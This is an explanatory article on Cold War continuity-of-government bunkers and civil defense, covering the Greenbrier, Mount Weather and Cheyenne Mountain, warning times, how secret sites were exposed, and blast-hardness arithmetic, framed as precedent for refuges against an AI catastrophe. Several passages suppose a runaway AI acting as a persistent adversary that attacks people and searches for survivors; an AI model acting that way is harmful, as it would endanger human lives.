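# Cold War government bunkers and civil defense as precedents for surviving an AI catastrophe

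## What the Cold War shelters were built to survive

During the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991), governments on both sides and in several neutral countries built hardened command posts, hidden sites for their officials and shelters for the public. They feared a nuclear war that might begin with little notice, and they wanted some of the state and the population to survive it. Many of these places still exist, and a few are still used for their original purpose. Researchers who study human extinction have since examined them as the closest existing equivalent to a shelter for the species. Whether the same experience would help anyone survive a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer and harder question.

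### Governments and populations

Continuity of government means the plans, sites and legal powers meant to keep a lawful government working after an attack. Civil defense means protecting the general population through shelters, evacuation and stockpiles. The two had different aims, though they often shared sirens, radios and budgets, and popular histories tend to treat them as one.

In the United States, continuity planning relied on laws as much as on bunkers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Continuity of Government* describes the line of presidential succession, which Congress lengthened in 1947 to twelve people: the vice president, the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and nine cabinet members. President Truman then ordered every department to plan how it would carry on its essential functions in an emergency, in Washington or elsewhere. Officials reviewed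 their agencies' functions, decided which were essential, and estimated how many people each of those needed. Those people would move to a relocation site equipped for them outside the capital. It was less clear what they would do once they got there, and some planners believed the federal government could do little or nothing after an all-out attack.

*Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, dates the permanent American civil defense program to December 1950. The program's success was measured in lives saved, and Yoshpe believed that proper preparation could save tens of millions. A plan for continuity of government could succeed even if most of the country died, as long as one lawful successor survived with the means to give orders. In July 1961 President Kennedy separated the two, assigning civil defense to the Pentagon and continuity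 to the Office of Emergency Planning.

### The effects that governed design

A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air. Engineers measure this blast by its overpressure, the air pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi) or bar (1 bar is about 14.5 psi). Around 5 psi will wreck an ordinary house. Engineers harden structures against blast with reinforced concrete or rock, heavy doors, and air-intake valves that slam shut before the pressure wave can get in.

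A bomb that explodes at or near the surface also sends a shock through the soil and rock. This ground shock can collapse a tunnel, and even a much weaker shock can throw people and equipment against the walls of an undamaged shelter. Designers built shelters deep to reduce the shock, and used springs or other mountings so that the contents would move less violently than the surrounding rock.

Fallout is radioactive dust. A fireball that touches the ground sucks up soil, which mixes with bomb debris and falls downwind over hours or days. A burst high in the air produces essentially no fallout nearby unless it rains, according to a military handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. This is one reason Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where both bombs exploded in the air, were a poor guide to what came later. Some debris did fall there as black rain, but the radiation that mattered most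 came directly from the explosions. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* puts the effective limit of such direct radiation at several kilometers. Anyone close enough to receive a lethal dose of it was more likely to die from the blast or the heat, whereas fallout carries the radiation hazard far beyond the reach of either.

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of energy that induces damaging currents in power lines, antennas and electronics. A bomb exploded high above the atmosphere can produce one over an area the size of a continent without directly hurting anyone on the ground. Protecting equipment requires a continuous metal shield around it and filters on every cable that passes through the shield. American scientists learned a good deal about the pulse from high-altitude tests over the Pacific in 1962, when the first American bunkers were already complete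 or well under way.

Heat and direct radiation also kill, but a buried structure strong enough to resist the blast will usually stop both, so they seldom determined how thick a wall had to be.

These effects led to two different kinds of shelter. A blast shelter has to withstand overpressure and ground shock, which makes it expensive, and the cost rises with the pressure it must resist. A fallout shelter needs only mass, ventilation and supplies. Its quality is measured by its protection factor, the dose a person would receive in the open divided by the dose inside, so someone in a shelter with a factor of 100 receives one hundredth of the outdoor dose. A good basement can qualify with little alteration. Fallout loses most of its strength within days or weeks, so the shelter also needs only modest endurance, the time it can support its occupants without supplies from outside.

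Bigger bombs changed the relative worth of the two. The atomic bombs of 1945 had yields in the range of thousands of tons of TNT. Within ten years, as Yoshpe recounts, both the weapons and the vocabulary had moved to the megaton, a million tons. The distance $R$ at which a blast reaches a given overpressure grows with the cube root of the yield $W$:

$$R \propto W^{1/3}$$

The hydrogen bomb made shelters much less useful in cities and much more useful in rural areas. A 15-megaton bomb has about a thousand times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, so it produces the same overpressure ten times as far away, over a hundred times the area. Damage that once reached two kilometers from the explosion would reach twenty, enough to cover most of a large city and its suburbs. Near such an explosion, only shelters deep in solid rock offered much hope, and more accurate missiles later put even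 those in doubt. A hundred kilometers downwind, the blast would do little or no damage, but whether a family survived the fallout could depend on having a cellar with enough earth over it.

### From hours of warning to minutes

A shelter protects only the people who are inside when the bomb arrives. In the early 1950s, planners could hope for several hours to get people inside, because Soviet bombers would have had to fly over the Arctic to reach North America.

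Soviet bombers were hard to detect. In *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) judged that the American warning system of 1953 was not much more advanced than that of the Second World War, and that it was increasingly doubtful the country's command authorities would survive a surprise attack. The Air Force wanted three to six hours of warning, according to Waters's official history, *Space Heritage*, to disperse the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear strike force, launch interceptors and start civil defense measures. In 1952 a summer study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed getting that warning from a chain of radars along the 69th parallel, the Distant Early Warning Line. Crews built 57 stations across 3,000 miles of the Arctic in two short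 summers. The Air Force said the line "may save millions of lives" by giving civil defense agencies time to act, according to *Burglar Alarm* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The United States and Canada declared it fully operational on July 31, 1957. Three weeks later the Soviet Union successfully flew its first intercontinental ballistic missile.

Such a missile covers the distance in about half an hour, and the new radars could detect only aircraft. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continent's joint air defense, told Time that against missiles the continent stood "almost as naked as it did in 1946." The line was still useful against Soviet bombers, which remained a threat for years, and its stations ran until 1993. But shelter planners could no longer count on the warning time it gave. Wainstein and colleagues call the arrival of the missile a "discontinuity" in what had until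 then been gradual improvement.

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of radars fielded from 1960, recovered some of the lost warning time. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* puts the warning at 15 minutes and assumes that citizens could use that time to take cover. The same passage gives more space to the bombers. Strategic Air Command was putting a growing share of its force on 15-minute alert, with crews sleeping beside the runway so they could take off in time. But 15 minutes was too short for a legislature to reach a bunker several hours' drive from the capital, or for people to evacuate a large city. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive even sooner.

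This undermined much of the earlier planning. Yoshpe describes how the federal civil defense agency planned for evacuation after 1953, then for a mixture of evacuation and shelter, and later in the decade focused on shelters again. Leaders' options narrowed too. They had to leave during a crisis before any attack, keep a refuge within minutes of their desks, or put a substitute somewhere safe in advance. Yoshpe lists difficulty in keeping pace with weapons technology among the chief reasons American civil defense was weak. The radar line, though not part of that program, illustrates the same difficulty. It went from proposal to operation in five years, which was remarkably quick, but the threat had changed by then.

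### Who got the protection

Governments facing the same weapons differed in whom they chose to protect. The United States mainly protected its leaders. It spent billions of dollars on bunkers for continuity of government, according to *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead 2015), while Yoshpe concluded that three decades of effort had left it with only a marginal civil defense program. Switzerland set out to protect everyone, and had blast shelters for over 85 percent of its citizens, according to a 1986 survival manual that Beckstead cites. The Soviet Union gave the best protection to its leaders, then to workers in key industries, and expected to evacuate much of the remaining urban population.

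### From bunkers to refuges

Interest in civil defense faded after 1991. CNA (2025), an American research organization, describes how civil defense agencies became emergency management agencies and the term "civil defense" dropped out of official use. It argues that the United States again faces threats to its territory. The idea of using shelters to prevent human extinction originated separately in a few academic papers that began to appear in 2007.

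The economist Robin Hanson gave the argument its mathematical form. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, starts from the observation that the severity $S$ of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of an event worse than some level $s$ is

$$P(S > s) = k s^{-\alpha}$$

with $k$ a constant. The smaller the exponent $\alpha$, the more the rare giant events matter, and below 1 they account for most of the expected harm. For deaths in war Hanson uses a figure of 0.41. If the law holds at the extreme, most of the people whom wars can be expected to kill will die in the very largest ones.

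The risk of extinction, and whether a refuge would reduce it, depend on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If they hardly differ, a disaster almost always either leaves many alive or kills everyone, so a refuge is pointless. On Hanson's numbers, the chance of an event that kills everyone is then about one in a thousand each year. If people differ a great deal, through distance, stockpiles, health or military strength, the yearly chance that nobody survives falls below one in three million, while the chance that fewer than a hundred people survive is one in 500,000. Hanson takes a hundred people living close together as the minimum from which humanity could recover. Most of the remaining extinction risk in this second case therefore comes from disasters that leave some people alive but too few to recover, and a well-stocked refuge could make up the difference. The figures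 are rough, as Hanson says, and they extend a curve far past any data. The dependence on how much people differ matters more than the figures, because an attacker that searches for survivors could remove much of the advantage of being remote or well supplied.

Hanson pointed out that governments had already built similar refuges to protect elites in a nuclear war, and suggested looking at how to adapt them. In a passage from the same year that Beckstead quotes, Jason Matheny wrote that elaborate bunkers existed for government leaders, but that there was no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge meant to preserve humanity. He also wrote that building refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than building them in space.

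The philosopher Karim Jebari argues in *Existential Risks* (2014) that Cold War shelters would do little for the survival of the species, and that their builders never intended them to. Public shelters packed in as many people as possible for a short stay, and official ones would have held a population well past childbearing age. Jebari proposes an underground refuge for about 150 people aged 18 to 40, with its own food production, a small nuclear reactor and provisions for at least a few decades. Crews would rotate every year or so to keep it occupied at all times, since anyone who entered after a pandemic had started might bring the infection in. Permanent occupation would also remove the need for warning time. Jebari uses a $2 billion missile submarine as a benchmark and allows that the refuge might cost ten times as much.

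"Refuge" has since become the usual word for a place designed to let a group survive a global catastrophe and help recovery afterwards. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) worked out what qualities a refuge would need, including isolation. Beckstead was doubtful about refuges in general, especially as protection against a powerful hostile force such as a runaway AI.

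Cold War bunker builders could assume that the war would end. Air Defense Command's history describes an exchange in which American reprisals leave the Soviet Union in shambles. Afterward, the fallout would decay and the people underground could come up. Stocking food, fuel and filters made sense because planners could estimate how long people would need to stay underground. An AI catastrophe might also end, if the systems responsible failed or stopped. But if they kept operating, the people in the shelter would face a persistent adversary, one that remains active and able to attack after the first blow, for an unknown length of time. How much of what governments learned about building, hiding, supplying and staffing their shelters would still apply if the war did not end?

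## The Greenbrier bunker and how secret shelters were exposed

The Greenbrier is a resort hotel at White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia, about 250 miles from Washington. From the early 1960s until 1992, the federal government kept a stocked and staffed bunker beneath one of the hotel's wings, where Congress was to live and legislate after a nuclear attack. A direct hit would have destroyed the bunker, so the planners relied on hiding this very large building from the Soviet Union.

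### Siting and construction

President Eisenhower wanted a relocation site for Congress before Congress did. American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground* quotes notes from a January 1955 White House meeting at which a senator asked what part Congress would play in an alert. Eisenhower replied that he had pursued the matter the year before, but "They said Cong not interested." By March 1956 the leaders of both parties had agreed to the idea. They sent the president of the Chesapeake & Ohio Railway, which owned the Greenbrier, a two-sentence letter introducing the Architect of the Capitol and asking for cooperation. According to HistoryNet, no other document links Congress to the bunker.

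In March 2026 a declassification panel released some of the photographs, blueprints and survey reports in the file on the choice of site and withheld the rest, according to the National Archives' *ISCAP Appeal 2019-056* (2026). HistoryNet suggests several reasons for the choice. The hotel was about five hours from Washington by car or train, well clear of an attack on the capital. The mountains might block some of the fallout, and the wind there tends to blow toward Washington rather than from it. Politicians already went there to play golf and meet donors. The government had also used the hotel during the Second World War, first to intern enemy diplomats and then as an army hospital.

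In 1957 the hotel announced that it would build a new West Virginia Wing. Accounts differ on whether digging began in 1958 or 1959 and whether the work ended in 1961 or 1962. They usually put the cost at $14 million, which the government paid to the railway rather than the hotel. The railway already hauled freight for the military.

Contractors poured 50,000 tons of concrete to make a two-level structure of 112,544 square feet, roughly the area of two football fields. Published figures for the thickness of the walls run from two feet, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Casper*, to between three and five feet in HistoryNet. (Casper was one of the project's code names. The last was Greek Island.)

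Some sources also get the bunker's depth wrong. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018) and Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* both put it 720 feet underground, which would make it more than twice as deep as Mount Weather, the government's bunker inside a Virginia mountain. The Orlando Sentinel's *Bunker spills secrets to public* makes clear that 720 feet is the distance the bunker runs into the hillside. Paul "Fritz" Bugas, who ran the site from 1970, says in PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas* that between 25 and almost 100 feet of earth lay over the entrance tunnel. That much earth will stop fallout radiation but offers little protection from a hydrogen bomb exploding overhead.

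The Mosler Safe Company of Ohio made four doors for the bunker, two of them wide enough for vehicles. Bedigan's *Inside the bunker that was a secret for five decades* reports that these two were 19.5 inches thick, and that one weighed more than 28 tons and the other more than 20. The museum estimates that the bunker could have withstood an explosion 15 to 30 miles away.

The bunker had 18 dormitories with 60 bunks each, enough for the 535 members of Congress and about as many staff. It also had separate chambers for the House and Senate, a cafeteria that seated 400, a clinic with an operating room, and a television studio where members could speak in front of a large photograph of the Capitol. An incinerator could double as a crematorium. Most accounts say the stores held food for 60 days, though NPR's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* says six months. Without outside power, fuel would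 have limited how long the bunker could operate. Bugas says the tanks held a little over 42,000 gallons of diesel, enough to run the generators for 40 to 45 days.

After the story was published, congressional leaders conceded the bunker's main weakness in a joint statement, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*. They described the site as "not capable of withstanding a direct nuclear blast" and said it had always been clear that disclosing its location would jeopardize the program.

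### Keeping the secret

The planners hid much of the bunker by letting the public use it. Trade shows and medical conventions met in an exhibit hall that was to become office space for congressional staff. Two auditoriums beside it, with about 440 and 130 seats, were to serve as the House and Senate chambers. A blast door would have cut all three rooms off from the hotel, but wallpaper and a decorator's screen covered its hinges in peacetime. American Heritage reports that guests who asked about the hinges might be told they were an "expansion joint." According to Bugas, the hotel also marked the exhibit hall as a public fallout shelter. This gave anyone who wondered about the concrete a partly true explanation.

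Between 12 and 15 government employees maintained the rest. They posed as employees of Forsythe Associates, a contractor that repaired the hotel's televisions and ran its audiovisual equipment. They did do this work, which Bugas says took 15 or 20 percent of their time. They lived in the surrounding towns and dressed like other hotel staff. Supplies usually came in the middle of the night. The crew also ran the generators then, because people were less likely to notice the smoke.

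Secrecy limited testing of the bunker. In winter, when the hotel was nearly empty, Bugas would shut as many as 50 cleared hotel employees and perhaps a hundred outside specialists in the bunker for 12 to 16 hours. A longer trial would have disrupted the hotel's routine and made people suspicious. So nobody found out how the bunker would perform with 1,100 occupants for a week, let alone the six weeks its fuel allowed.

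Gup reported in Time in August 1992 that only half a dozen members of Congress knew about the bunker, although every member had an assigned bunk. A staff member retyped the assignments after every election. The secrecy improved security, but it meant that hundreds of legislators would have had to learn of the plan, accept it and leave their homes during a crisis.

The builders and the neighbors were harder to fool. Randy Wickline, a construction worker, later said that "a fool would have known" it was a shelter. According to the museum, a contractor who had installed 110 urinals in a supposed exhibit hall asked the hotel's manager what he was going to exhibit. Residents asked the hotel's historian, Robert Conte, why a town of 3,000 people had a 7,000-foot runway.

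The press heard rumors too. In 1959, with the hole barely dug, editors at the Charleston Gazette wrote to the hotel, "We hear you are building a bomb shelter for the President." A vice president of the hotel replied that he knew nothing about a bomb shelter for the president, and listed the exhibit hall, meeting rooms and guest rooms under construction. His denial was accurate because the shelter was for Congress. Conte calls this "a secret within a secret," since most of the town also knew about the shelter but thought it was for the president.

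Nobody took the matter further for three decades, partly out of loyalty to the country and fear of war, but also because the hotel was by far the largest employer in the area and several generations of the same families worked there. Peggy Boso, a retired teacher, told Smithsonian magazine that people kept quiet because the bunker put food on the table. Ann Tate Bell recalled that a construction worker gave her brother, then eight or nine, a ride in a new elevator at the site. Their father, who ran the local airport and had a security clearance, was horrified. He had the boy call in his friends and lectured them all never to mention it. Conte told the Orlando Sentinel that raising the subject was "almost a social faux pas."

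Soviet intelligence may have known about the bunker during the three decades when newspapers did not report it. A foreign agent could have noticed the runway and the concrete as easily as a local child did, and would have had no reason to tell anyone but Moscow.

### Gup's investigation

Ted Gup, an investigative reporter at Time, had already written about Mount Weather. An anonymous source told him about the Greenbrier, and he was writing the story for the Washington Post. Conte understands that the source was someone in the federal government who objected to paying for a nuclear bunker after the Cold War had ended. Conte estimates that upkeep had passed $1 million a year in the late 1980s.

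Gup arrived in February 1992 and asked for a room in the West Virginia Wing. In an account published in Deseret News, the hotel's president, Ted Kleisner, says that nobody ever asked for that wing, that the hotel looked into Gup's background, and that Gup had booked on the pretext of a travel story. Gup, however, told American Heritage that he walked into Kleisner's office without an appointment and said he was writing about a secret government installation beneath the hotel. Kleisner let him stay, warned him that the story would end his career, and added, "There is no such facility under this resort."

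The hotel kept track of Gup's calls, and he noticed the staff watching him. He saw a high-speed shredder in what was supposed to be a television repair shop, and books about nuclear war on Bugas's office shelves. He also had photographs of the bunker and people willing to talk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) names one as John Londis, the first manager of the Forsythe operation at the Greenbrier, who was by then 76 and retired in Florida.

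Once Bugas realized how much Gup knew, he asked his superiors to let him show Gup the bunker and explain why it mattered, hoping Gup would drop the story. Kleisner supported the idea, but an official from the Defense Department's criminal investigators refused. Gup has since said that nothing the two men could have said would have changed his mind.

The government appealed to the newspaper instead. Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, spoke to Katharine Graham, who ran the Post's parent company. House Speaker Thomas Foley met the executive editor, Leonard Downie. Editors told the Los Angeles Times that Foley argued for holding the story because it might endanger national security and embarrass a House already caught up in scandals. Kleisner suggested that the leaders announce the bunker themselves and give its staff medals. One of Foley's aides turned this down, certain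 that few people would be interested.

The Washington Times heard about the story and published a shorter version on May 29, 1992. Gup's article, *The Ultimate Congressional Hideaway*, appeared in the Post's Sunday magazine two days later. Gup wrote that the Greenbrier "relied more on the element of secrecy than on any mountain of rock," and that many local people knew of some hidden installation there. Within a day of the article's publication, Foley wrote to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney recommending that the government stop supporting the site. The government gave up its lease in 1995. The hotel now runs tours of part of the bunker and rents out the rest for storing company records.

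### The dispute over publication

Bugas has always maintained that Gup harmed the country. His crew had kept the bunker constantly ready, and he told PBS that it could have taken in Congress within four to eight hours. The leaders' joint statement made a similar complaint. Richard Gephardt, the House majority leader, signed it but also issued his own statement calling the site "a relic of the Cold War which probably ought to be mothballed," according to another Deseret News report.

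Gup answered that there was little left to harm, because the plan dated from a time when the threat was bombers and warning times were long, and the Greenbrier was an hour from Washington even by air. Downie gave much the same reason for publishing. Bugas replied that wars do not start without notice. He expected tension to build over days or weeks, and said the government had detailed plans for moving Congress during that time.

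But moving Congress early could itself have been dangerous. Gup argues that if the whole legislature had left the capital during a crisis, the Soviet Union might have concluded that the United States was about to attack and struck first. On this view, the government did not use the bunker during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 because doing so might have started the war. Conte broadly agrees, and says the plan could work only "if you knew when the war was going to start." The crisis is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Congress had adjourned on October 13, before it began, and most members were campaigning in their home states. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold War relic a tourist draw* reports that the government came within 12 hours of sending members to West Virginia, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

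The two sides also disagree about whether members of Congress could bring their families. Tip O'Neill, a former speaker, told Gup that he lost interest in the plan when he learned that his wife could not come. Bugas says that later plans provided for spouses and young children, with room for 1,400 dependents in a pressurized area next to the bunker. Both may be telling the truth, in which case O'Neill, one of the few members of Congress who had been told about the bunker, either never heard about the change or did not believe it. Such secrecy might have made the plan harder to carry out.

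Gup also argues that his sources, who worked in national security, would never have talked if they had thought the site was still viable. This argument is weaker, because people who believed in the bunker, like Bugas, had no reason to call a reporter. The leak would have come from doubters even if they were few.

Gup seems to be right on the main point, that missiles had made the bunker useless against a surprise attack before the builders finished it. It might have been of some use in a slow crisis, if leaders had been willing to risk the signal an evacuation would send, but publication ended that possibility. Gup also says that exposure forced Congress to make a more realistic plan. Nobody outside the government can check this, since any new plan is also secret.

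### Three other exposures

Mount Weather was a more important site, meant for the president, the Cabinet and the Supreme Court. Crews began enlarging an old experimental mine there in 1954 and finished the bunker in 1958. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, descending toward Dulles airport in bad weather, flew into the mountain about a mile and a half from the facility, killing all 92 people aboard. *In a Place that Doesn’t Exist*, an account on the aviation history site Check-Six, reports that the crash cut the facility's main telephone line and that sheriff's officers closed off the crash site on orders from Mount Weather's federal security agents. A spokesman made reporters more curious by declining to say what the place was for. Julius Becton, who later headed the Federal Emergency Management Agency, said that rescuers had also wondered why so many cars were parked near an empty mountaintop.

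The government still did not acknowledge the bunker. Seventeen years later Time described its tunnels, reservoirs and doors in detail, using county, state and federal records and interviews with more than 100 current and former officials. Residents had long known something was there, because the county road to it stayed clear when snow blocked all the others. Defense experts assumed the Soviet Union had known its location and purpose from the start.

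Until 1963 the British public knew almost nothing about the government's plans for regional seats of government, a network of bunkers from which officials would run what remained of each part of the country. That year a group of anti-war activists who called themselves Spies for Peace broke into the bunker at Warren Row, near Reading, and photographed and copied the documents inside. They used these to write a pamphlet, *Danger! Official Secret RSG-6*, and sent 4,000 copies to newspapers, politicians and other activists. Marchers handed it out that Easter on the annual walk from the nuclear weapons establishment at Aldermaston.

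Besides its shelters, the American government had a standby censorship office that would have controlled the news in wartime. A vice president of the broadcaster CBS had agreed to lead it, and about 40 other civilian executives had agreed to serve. Gup's 1992 article in Time cites a 1965 memo showing that the office's manuals and regulations were already in storage. After press reports revealed the office in 1970, the government formally dissolved it but quietly gave its duties to another part of the bureaucracy.

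| Secret | Route of exposure | Began | Exposed | Years of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier | Insiders, long after builders and townspeople had guessed | 1958 or 1959 | 1992 | about 33 |
| Mount Weather | Accident, then public records and interviews | 1954 | 1974 | about 20 |
| Regional seat at Warren Row | Documents copied in a break-in | late 1950s | 1963 | about 5 |
| Standby censorship office | Press reports, original source unknown | 1965 or earlier | 1970 | at least 5 |

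The table gives the number of years before each shelter first received national publicity. Excavations that large are hard to hide from people who live nearby, so if the table instead gave the time before outsiders worked out that there was a shelter, the Greenbrier's figure would fall to about a year, and Mount Weather's would probably be short too.

The damage from exposure varied too. The Greenbrier closed because it had been protected mainly by the secrecy of its location. Mount Weather had several hundred feet of hard rock above it and stayed in service after the crash, although some experts doubted that it would survive a direct hit from a modern weapon. The censorship office could continue under another name because it consisted mainly of people and paper.

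All four cases are known failures, so they cannot show how often such secrets fail. That would require knowing how many other sites there were, including any still hidden. William Arkin, a Washington Post reporter, has indicated to NPR that Congress now has a replacement for the Greenbrier and that he knows where it is, but he will not reveal the location. If secrets like that one have lasted for decades, an average taken from the table would make secrecy look more fragile than it is. The average could also make secrecy look stronger than it is, because an enemy that found a shelter would have kept quiet and added it to its list of targets.

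## Cheyenne Mountain and the effect of missile accuracy

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that watched for Soviet bombers and missiles, never hid its bunker. Two generals set off ceremonial dynamite charges to start work at Cheyenne Mountain, outside Colorado Springs, in June 1961, and newspapers were covering it within months. Unlike the Greenbrier's planners, who had counted on Soviet ignorance, NORAD assumed that the Soviet Union would know exactly where to aim and relied on the mountain's granite for protection.

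Planning for the bunker began before the missile threat. According to *The storied history of Cheyenne Mountain* (Laslie, 2020), General Partridge told his staff in January 1956 to start planning an underground center, because his building at Ent Air Force Base was too small and too easy to sabotage or bomb. By 1958 he wanted a site that was away from other prime targets and could keep operating after a thermonuclear explosion. A RAND Corporation study recommended a granite mountain near Colorado Springs.

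### Inside the mountain

Crews removed nearly 700,000 tons of granite to make room for a complex of about five acres. The rock was less sound than the planners had hoped. CSPM's *NORAD*, by a Space Force historian, reports that engineers found cracks running parallel to the planned corridors and turned the layout by 70 degrees. Workers drove 110,000 bolts into the rock, some of them 32 feet long. Where two corridors crossed under an especially weak patch, they had to pour a concrete shell between 4 and 14 feet thick, which cost about $2.7 million and delayed the project. In the spring of 1965, snowmelt flooded the access tunnel, and crews brought in some of the electronics by rowboat.

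NORAD declared the center fully operational on April 20, 1966. The cost estimate at the groundbreaking had been $66 million, including equipment. Air Force Magazine's *Fifty Years of Mission in the Mountain* (2016) puts the final cost at $142 million, roughly ten times the figure usually given for the Greenbrier.

The access tunnel was the first defense against blast. It runs into the mountain, curves, and comes out again farther along the slope, with the command center off to one side. A shock wave that hits a dead end reflects, which multiplies the pressure on the end wall. Because the tunnel is open at both ends, most of the wave would pass through. The blast doors are in the side of the tunnel, and each is about three feet thick and weighs 25 tons. Behar explains in *The Secret World of NORAD* that they open outward so that a passing wave would push them shut. Machinery closes them in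 about 45 seconds, and if it fails, two people can close them by hand. During the Cold War, the staff usually kept one closed.

Air had to come in from outside, so workers fitted the ducts with 58 valves that each weigh 8,500 pounds and close automatically under pressure. Filters behind the valves remove fallout and chemical or biological agents.

Cheyenne Mountain's fifteen steel buildings stand on more than 1,300 springs that protect them from ground shock, and an 18-inch gap between the walls and the rock gives the buildings room to move. Brookings' *Construction of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) (Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado)* lists each spring as about four feet long, with a maximum load of 65,000 pounds. Some histories count only 937 springs because the complex opened with eleven buildings and grew later.

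Welded steel plate three-eighths of an inch thick covers the buildings and helps keep out electromagnetic pulse. Officials disagree about whether the designers intended this protection. Admiral William Gortney, who commanded NORAD in 2015, said the center "wasn't really designed to be that way." Steve Rose, the site's deputy director, told Roughton in *Beyond the Blast Doors* that the original designers had accounted for the pulse as one of the effects of a nuclear explosion. Both could be partly right, because NORAD settled on the design before the Pacific tests of 1962 showed how far a pulse could reach, but contractors did not start on the steel buildings until March 1963.

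The complex has its own generators, about 500,000 gallons of diesel, reservoirs cut into the rock, and a natural spring that the excavators found by chance. Behar reports that the power could last for months, but a history of Cold War bunkers quoted in Military Wiki's *Cheyenne Mountain nuclear bunker* gives thirty days. At full output, the six present generators would burn the diesel in about four weeks, so the power would last for months only if the staff used much less than the generators can produce.

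### The arithmetic of a hard target

Sources differ on what the mountain could withstand. Roughton writes only that its builders meant it to survive "a direct nuclear attack." Behar gives 30 kilotons, almost certainly a mistake for 30 megatons. The most specific rating, weapons of up to 30 megatons with an overpressure of 600 psi at the mountain's surface, comes from Schaffel's *The Emerging Shield* (1991), an official Air Force history, as quoted by Military Wiki. Another common rating is a 30-megaton explosion within one nautical mile (about 1.15 miles).

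Two quantities decide whether a warhead destroys a target rated in this way. One is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion exceeds the target's rating. It grows with the cube root of the yield, as blast distances do generally. An approximation long used in studies of missile forces is

$$R_L \approx 2.62\left(\frac{Y}{H}\right)^{1/3}$$

with the lethal radius $R_L$ in nautical miles, the yield $Y$ in megatons and the hardness $H$ in psi. It works because, at several hundred psi, the pressure is roughly proportional to the bomb's energy divided by the volume the blast has filled. For 30 megatons at one nautical mile it gives about 540 psi, so the two versions of the mountain's rating agree fairly well.

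The other quantity is accuracy. Analysts measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of a missile's warheads land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions, following a bell curve, the chance that one warhead lands close enough to destroy the target is

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{\,(R_L/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is one half by definition. The formula assumes that the missile works and that the attacker knows the target's position.

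For a 20-megaton warhead and a target rated at 600 psi, the cube root of 20/600 is 0.322, and multiplying by 2.62 gives a lethal radius of 0.84 nautical miles. With a CEP of one nautical mile, the exponent is 0.84 squared, or 0.71. The target's chance of surviving is 0.5 raised to that power, or 61 percent, which leaves the warhead a 39 percent chance of destroying it. If the CEP falls to half a mile, the exponent quadruples and the chance of destruction rises to 86 percent. At a quarter of a mile, it exceeds 99 percent.

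The table gives the same calculation for a smaller warhead and for a target eight times as hard.

| Chance that one warhead destroys the target | CEP 2 nautical miles | CEP 1 | CEP 0.5 | CEP 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 megatons against 600 psi | 5% | 18% | 54% | 96% |
| 20 megatons against 600 psi | 12% | 39% | 86% | over 99% |
| 20 megatons against 4,800 psi | 3% | 12% | 39% | 86% |

Halving a missile's CEP helps the attacker as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful, and better guidance does not need a bigger rocket. To cancel each halving, the defender has to make the target eight times as hard by pouring more concrete or digging deeper.

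The planners first expected weapons that were small and inaccurate by later standards. History of Information's *The Origins of NORAD* gives the original goal as a 70 percent chance that the center would keep functioning after an attack with a five-megaton weapon. Astore, a historian and former Air Force officer, adds that this assumed a CEP of three miles. The goal does not fit the later rating of 600 psi. Against a target that hard, one such warhead would succeed only about 2 percent of the time, and it would take about sixteen to lower the odds of survival to 70 percent. Either the planners expected a large salvo or they set the goal for a much weaker structure and then hardened the design.

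Improvements in Soviet missiles soon made those assumptions outdated. Accuracy figures for these missiles are estimates, and Western and Russian ones often disagree, but they clearly show improvement. The R-16, the main Soviet intercontinental missile of the early 1960s, carried between 3 and 6 megatons and had a CEP of about one and a half nautical miles. With a five-megaton warhead, it would have had roughly an 8 percent chance of destroying a target hardened to 600 psi. The much heavier R-36 began to enter service within about a year of the mountain's opening. Estimates of its CEP center on about half a nautical mile, and those of its mid-1970s successor, the R-36M, on about a quarter. With a 20-megaton warhead, like the one in the example, the chance would be 86 percent for the R-36 and over 99 percent for the R-36M. On these figures, a single warhead's chance of destroying the unchanged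 bunker rose from under one in ten to near certainty in about fifteen years.

These percentages are not the real chance of destroying Cheyenne Mountain, because the 600 psi rating applies to the pressure outside, which threatens the tunnel, the doors and the valves. Chambers under 1,800 feet or more of granite fail instead from shock traveling down through the rock or, if the bomb is big enough, from the crater reaching them. Peak pressure is a poor guide even for shallow concrete structures. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin 2019), a history of the search for missile bases that could survive an attack, explains that the total push delivered in the first moments of the blast turned out to predict damage better.

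Crater sizes were uncertain too. The only American measurements from very large bombs exploded near the surface came from tests on Pacific coral. A survey of those craters in 1984 and 1985 supported calculations that a six-megaton bomb on soil would leave a crater less than half as wide as the one given in the government's older manual. This suggested that a single bomb was less likely to blast down to the chambers than people had once thought. But nobody had exploded a bomb of that size on granite, and an attacker did not need to reach the chambers. Collapsing both ends of the tunnel would trap the staff, and cutting the cables and radio links outside would prevent them from doing their jobs.

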